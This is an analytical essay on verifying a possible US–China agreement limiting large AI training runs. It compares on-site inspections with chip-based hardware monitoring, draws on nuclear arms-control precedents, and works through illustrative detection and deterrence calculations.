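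The same calculation gives a less favourable result for computing. A training run of 10^24 operations takes about 29 days on 1,000 H100s, and at least one of 13 random visits in a year would have a 66 per cent chance of falling within it. On 10,000 H100s the run takes about three days, and the chance drops to 10 per cent. Both figures assume that inspectors would recognise the run, though the operator could stop it within minutes.

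### Who uses remote monitoring

Inspection systems other than nuclear safeguards differ a good deal in how much they rely on instruments. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper from a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database at Uppsala University to compare 99 verification arrangements from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

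Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for treaties between two states. Hundreds of countries can't easily organise inspections of one another, and an accused government has more trouble dismissing a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

States inspecting each other have sometimes preferred people to instruments. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Thirty people can watch one factory gate, but the IAEA has a much stronger reason to install cameras because it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

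The inspectorates that use remote monitoring most also send inspectors to a great many places, so the Uppsala finding doesn't show that remote monitoring replaces visits. The finding may reflect the number of sites as much as the type of inspector. It is also a weak guide to a deal between the United States and China alone, because bilateral agreements have used remote monitoring least. But the two countries have far more data centres than there were missile factories in 1987, so they might need the IAEA's methods even without an international inspectorate.

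### What carries over to AI chips

The fuel-plant method would adapt well to declared computing sites. Commitments sent while a job is running would serve as the prompt declarations, and the operator would keep the supporting data for an agreed time. Saving a 2-terabyte model every hour for 20 days would take 960 terabytes of storage, which would cost little compared with the $300 million price of 10,000 chips.

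Chips also resemble nuclear material in that inspectors can list and count them. Krawec compares a report listing all the hardware in a data centre to the inventory that a nuclear plant must file. Krawec rates the feasibility of such reports as low for now, because no central body could demand them and keep them confidential. The obstacle is institutional, since operators already need to know what equipment they own.

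Rough calculations in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less, if an agreement covered only development that needed a great deal of computing in data centres. That depends on engineers first developing secure ways to check the chips without exposing customers' secrets, and on consumer chips not offering a way round the rules.

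The comparison fails for models because people can copy them. An accurate inventory will show a shortage if someone steals uranium, but copying a model leaves the original in place and changes no inventory. After a monitoring gap of even one week, inspectors could recount a site's chips, confirm that all of them were there, and still not know whether the chips had trained a forbidden model or how many copies now existed.

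Nuclear inspectors also have more time than AI inspectors would. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of low-enriched uranium within a year and of highly enriched uranium within a month, because a government needs time to turn either into a weapon. An AI model is ready to use when its training run ends. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to interrupt a three-day run, so at large sites the instruments would have to alert inspectors.

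Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI differs less from nuclear technology in this respect, since an enrichment plant can also serve civilian or military ends, though inspectors there can measure uranium. AI inspectors could check compliance with a limit on computing more reliably than they could judge whether a model was dangerous.

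The pay gap with industry would make it harder for an inspectorate to recruit the few people with the right expertise. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could still employ ordinary technicians to count chips and examine seals.

The rules for verifying an AI agreement would also go out of date faster. Seventy-five kilograms of uranium-235 is as useful for a bomb now as it was forty years ago, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures have changed little since 1997. The Uppsala researchers estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, and each new generation of chips could require new seals, sensors and reference measurements.

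The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends that governments start with a limited system for AI that they can expand quickly. Speed would matter more than it did for the IAEA, which took about six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the Additional Protocol. If the computing needed for a given AI capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, it would shrink by a factor of about 700 over six years.

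## Whether working hardware would make inspections unnecessary

Of the eight detailed proposals for AI agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and four include monitoring functions on the chip. Aaron Scher of MIRI is an author of three of the eight, so the proposals are not fully independent of one another. They differ on which method to rely on most, and therefore on how many visits governments would still need if the hardware worked as intended.

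### Hardware in place of most inspections

Supporters of hardware argue that it can monitor a site all year, costs little per check and reveals less than an inspector would see. CSET's simulations support the point about cost, at least for catching smugglers.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that monitoring hardware can protect secrets better than inspectors can. Inspectors remember what they see, and nobody can prove that they have forgotten it. Experts from both sides can read all of a monitoring program's code and confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the agreement allows. According to O'Gara and colleagues, reports from such hardware could cover how much computing a developer used, which data and training techniques it chose, and which deployments had taken place. An inspector would have to read the developer's most valuable files to learn as much.

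Harack concedes that companies didn't design today's confidential computing to withstand a great power, and that it would be unwise to trust it with state secrets. Under the proposed remedy, the hardware would produce commitments while a job is running. The host would later bring its data to a very secure data centre that both governments oversee, where approved programs would test the data against the commitments. People would still have to guard that building and make sure that the hardware producing the commitments was genuine. The plan would therefore replace many visits to ordinary data centres with intensive human supervision of one site, which could still save a great deal of work.

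The argument also applies only to chips inside the scheme. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if nobody can find hidden facilities, the verifier monitors only the computing that governments choose to show. Expiring licences would avoid this problem, but only if nearly every useful chip had a lock that its owner couldn't break.

Working hardware is also some way off. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that uses network taps and re-runs jobs on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing other mechanisms on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these mechanisms and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in this equipment but still expects governments to combine it with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

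### Inspectors in place of missing hardware

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that greater physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

Locating chips is the simplest example. A chip can prove its location remotely only if nobody has extracted its secret key, and MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract one from current chips. Inspectors who count the chips and install cameras at the exits don't need to trust the chips, and they could start almost immediately.

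A less obvious example is a limit on connection speed. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry the text of questions and answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking and monitoring the cables, without seeing any code.

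This could work because sending text takes far less bandwidth than sending model updates. As a rough example, if a group writes 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, its link has to carry 0.4 megabytes a second. At that rate, a full update for a model with a trillion two-byte weights, which is 2 terabytes, would take about 58 days to send. Compressing the update a thousandfold would cut that to less than an hour and a half, so the limit on link speed would have to account for progress in compression. A group could also train a model by itself. At the realistic speed used earlier, 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but more than six years to reach 10^25. Slow links would therefore be much more useful under a higher training limit.

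There is also a political argument for relying on inspectors. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, argues that rivals can agree to physical inspection but will probably never agree on a chip that both trust. American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile factories, which is some evidence that rivals can agree to inspection. The claim about chips is a prediction, and Harack's jointly overseen data centre is an attempt to prove it wrong.

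Physical access can't replace every kind of monitoring hardware, because inspectors who arrive in June can't observe what a chip computed in March. Access may also be harder to obtain than technology. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and a government that had it might open its data centres to a rival's inspectors for a few years while engineers finished the hardware. It would be less likely to accept inspectors permanently. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a similar sequence, in which inspectors at first have continuing access to the chips and later mechanisms reduce the need for inspectors.

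### Monitoring first, with inspections as a backstop

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring but keep inspections. Their monitoring network would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites to investigate anomalies or at a government's request, and would also make routine visits to the most important facilities.

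Their most distinctive proposal is that sufficiently suspicious data should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. They argue that in the past, governments have not demanded challenge inspections of suspected violators with powerful protectors. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power, and its rival might keep quiet for fear of retaliation or of spoiling a trade deal. An automatic trigger would help in either case.

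The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is a partial precedent. It would authorise inspectors to investigate events that remote sensors had detected, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that the treaty isn't on track to enter into force. A member state would also have to request each inspection, so sensor data could support a request but couldn't trigger an inspection by itself.

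An automatic trigger needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 declared sites, and each has a 5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm each year. That would trigger about 50 unnecessary inspections a year, but MIRI's draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Even at 1 per cent, false alarms would use up half of that quota. The parties could require a second source of evidence before a visit, but each extra requirement would give a cheat another way to prevent a visit.

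They would also have to decide who runs the trigger. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?*, which uses the same Uppsala data, recommends starting with government oversight of laboratories while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. Without such a body, the United States and China would have to agree on the trigger's code and data in advance, then accept its results even when inconvenient.

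Some of the proposed sources of data would be more useful than others against a determined government. A cheating operator wouldn't volunteer incriminating readings, and its government might control the electricity company. Export records would be harder to falsify if the chips came from another country. None of the data would help much with a small cluster built from unrecorded chips.

### Independent layers and informants

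Baker and colleagues give challenge inspections a much smaller role. They list inspections for undeclared clusters among 15 supplementary mechanisms, each of which they consider either too limited to settle a question alone or clearly possible to evade. Inspectors would first need a suspected site, perhaps from satellite images, and would struggle to detect underwater facilities or training spread over many small ones. Baker and colleagues put more trust in tracking chips from the factory and in people who know about a violation, because both could work even if the chips were scattered.

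Large AI projects involve many potential informants. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, those for Llama 3 list 529 and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. These figures leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. A government that wanted to defeat a chip's security would also need rare specialists. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States had only 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students, and that the few best groups knew one another.

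The verifier could meet employees in person at regular intervals instead of waiting for someone to come forward. Before each meeting, employees could privately check their employer's declarations about their own work. If the developer had submitted a false training record, any engineer who knew could tell the verifier.

This approach is weakest against a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs. That problem looks more serious at the end of 2026 than when they wrote, because AI agents now do much more of AI research.

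Informants also don't make inspections unnecessary. To discourage false allegations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only when someone can confirm their claims independently. If an engineer reports a hall of unregistered chips, the obvious way to confirm the report is to inspect the site. The proposal would give inspectors fewer and better-chosen places to visit.

A paper by American, Chinese and other researchers suggests that specialists in both countries can accept a mixed approach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. It adds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing.

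### What each method would catch

The table shows where the methods overlap across the four ways to cheat. It assumes that the hardware works as designed and that inspectors have the access they need.

| Way to cheat | Hardware alone | Inspections alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report from a known site | Good, because re-running jobs and accounting for chip-hours can expose the lie | Poor for past work, because the host controls the logs | Good, with inspectors looking for bypass cables and uncounted chips |
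| Tampered chip | Poor if the altered chip still sends normal reports | Fair to good if inspectors choose chips at random and tampering leaves a trace | Better, because chips that go silent show inspectors where to look |
| Chip moved elsewhere | Good across borders, poor across a city | Good at showing that a chip is missing, poor at finding it | Good at noticing a move quickly, but the new site may stay unknown |
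| Undeclared cluster | Almost none, unless the chips have working locks | Good once inspectors have the address, otherwise very poor | Little better, unless gaps in the registry produce a lead |

Challenge inspections and chip-based monitoring complement each other most at declared sites. Improving the hardware at those sites does very little to help find an undeclared cluster, and a government planning to cheat would know that. The verifier would gain more from informants, satellite images and a better record of old chip sales.

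### Combining two chances of detection

A simple calculation shows how much two methods can gain from each other. It is an illustration, because nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI agreement. Let a be the chance that hardware detects a particular violation and b the chance that inspectors do. If the methods fail independently, the violation escapes only when both miss it, so

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

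With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the chance that both methods miss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of detection is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the better method alone.

This result no longer holds if inspectors go only where the hardware tells them to. A government that suppresses the alert then also prevents the visit, and the two methods fail together. A more general version of the formula makes this clear:

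P(detection) = a + (1 − a) × c,

where c is the chance that inspectors find a violation the hardware has missed. If the methods are independent, c equals b and the result is again 0.8. If every visit needs an alert, c is zero and the result is only 0.6. Visits can still confirm what the hardware has found, but they can't find anything it has missed.

The difference grows when the cheat is good at defeating hardware. Suppose it reduces the hardware's chance of detecting it from 0.6 to 0.1. The table also assumes that giving up half the independent visits halves inspectors' chance of finding something on their own.

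| How the verifier chooses sites | Chance of detection with ordinary cheating (a = 0.6) | Chance of detection if the cheat suppresses most alerts (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit follows a hardware alert (c = 0) | 60% | 10% |
| Half the visits have another trigger (c = 0.25) | 70% | 33% |
| No visit depends on an alert (c = 0.5) | 80% | 55% |

The last row looks best because the calculation counts an alert as a detection. But governments may want physical proof before they act, and a verifier would not get any if it never inspected the sites that triggered alerts. It would have to divide its visits between those sites and sites with no alerts.

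Some visits should therefore be random, and others should follow evidence from sources other than the monitored hardware, such as a tip from an employee. Random selection works best for declared sites, because the verifier has a list to choose from. With 20 visits a year, the verifier would need other leads for undeclared sites.

Inspections can share a weakness with the hardware even when they are triggered separately. If both rely on the same chip registry, a chip missing from it may escape both. If the same laboratory approves the sensors and trains the inspectors, one mistaken assumption about tampering could cause errors in both. A host could also expel inspectors and disconnect monitors on the same day. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the verification methods so that both sides can trust them, and keeping others secret so that a cheat can't prepare for every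 check.

### How much detection is enough to deter

A verifier doesn't have to catch every violation if the prospect of being caught is bad enough. A second illustration shows the relationship. Let G be what a government gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of detection. It expects to gain (1 − p)G and to lose pL, so cheating doesn't pay if

p > G ÷ (G + L).

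If the gain and the loss are equal, p has to exceed 50 per cent. If the loss is four times the gain, p has to exceed only 20 per cent. The 80 per cent in the first illustration would deter a government unless it stood to gain more than four times what it could lose. At 10 per cent, a gain of just over a ninth of the loss would make cheating worthwhile.

The formula assumes that a government gives up its gains if it is caught. That is reasonable if inspectors seize the chips before training ends, but a government with a copy of the finished model may keep its advantage. If it does, the condition becomes p > G ÷ L.

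| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Detection needed if the cheat loses the model | Detection needed if it keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | More than 67% | No chance of detection is enough |
| Equal | More than 50% | No chance of detection is enough |
| Four times as large | More than 20% | More than 25% |
| Nine times as large | More than 10% | More than 11% |

Late detection matters most when penalties are modest. Daley (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Proving the Negative* without the arithmetic, observing that catching a run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley wants chips that report during training, a fast challenge procedure, and agreed, escalating consequences, such as extra inspections followed by loss of market access.

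Hardware has an advantage over inspectors because it can raise an alarm while a run is in progress. But inspectors may add more to L than to p, because photographs of an illegal cluster could persuade other governments to impose penalties when a disputed sensor reading alone would not.

The expected loss also depends on how likely other countries are to carry out the threatened punishment. If a government expects them to punish it only half the time, a loss of four times the gain becomes an expected loss of twice the gain, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a government can't build up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones.

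G is the hardest number to estimate. A government that believed a secret model would give it lasting military superiority might consider the gain far greater than any sanction. Daley adds that a country with a commanding lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. In that case, a better mixture of hardware and inspectors wouldn't produce an agreement.

### The political cost of each method

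**Spying.** Governments fear that foreign inspectors will steal secrets or look for military targets. According to Baker and colleagues, hosts have long dealt with this in nuclear arms control by accompanying inspectors everywhere. But monitoring data can reveal secrets too. A host can cover a machine before an inspector walks past, but it may not realise that five years of power readings reveal its research schedule. Daley points out that a series of brief reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are and how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis. The other side could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

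Daley describes a vicious circle in which a host that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so the other side has more doubts and asks for more access. The proposed remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the host check what the verifier has collected, kept and passed on. It isn't known whether this can work against a hostile state. For a narrow question, hardware is probably less intrusive than a resident inspector, but the advantage shrinks as the verifier collects more kinds of data and keeps them longer.

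Some hardware could switch off a data centre from another continent, which inspectors can't do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists remote deactivation among its possible mechanisms and would let its executive council disable chips if the council couldn't verify compliance. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include some form of kill switch. The American and Chinese vetoes in the treaty's council wouldn't protect either country against someone who had stolen the shutdown key, so armed forces that relied on AI would have good reason to refuse such hardware.

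The draft also has a less technical option, which would require operators to turn the chips off if the verifier couldn't get enough assurance. Inspectors or another approved method would continually confirm that the chips stayed off. That would avoid the danger of a stolen key, but the host would have to accept inspectors or monitoring equipment for as long as the chips were off.

**False alarms.** A sensor can raise thousands of alarms without any official hearing about them, while a mistaken challenge inspection is a public accusation. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government gains less from complying if it may be punished anyway. In the deterrence illustration, when the gain and the loss are equal, a 10 per cent chance that an honest government is punished by mistake raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 50 to 55 per cent. Inspectors can reduce this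 problem by checking alerts before anyone imposes a penalty, so hardware with many false alarms would increase the need for visits.

A host can refuse to admit inspectors, and it can also disconnect a monitor or withhold the data behind a commitment. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Such a rule would make a refusal stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose one suspected government in ten is cheating. If 90 per cent of cheats and 30 per cent of honest governments refuse a visit, a refusal raises the chance of cheating from 10 to only 25 per cent. If a penalty cuts those rates to 60 and 2 per cent, a refusal raises the chance to 77 per cent.

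The penalty for refusing an inspection works only if honest governments can safely accept one. A military data centre might hold secrets that no foreigner could safely see, so the agreement would need rules for managed access that made a visit tolerable. Without them, an honest government might refuse and take the penalty, and the other side would again learn little from the refusal.

Hardware and inspectors would both leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement could use against it. Daley recalls that critics of a complete nuclear test ban stressed that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but whether it was practical depended on the geology and on whether the tester could hide all the digging. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly point to the possibility of hidden clusters or undetectable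 tampering.

Daley suggests that both sides should agree on which kinds of cheating to test and then have a trusted panel publish how often the checks succeed. Scientists from many countries spent two decades on comparable work for the nuclear test ban, before and during the negotiations. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, starting with separate national trials or unofficial joint ones, because the technology would change before a twenty-year programme could finish.
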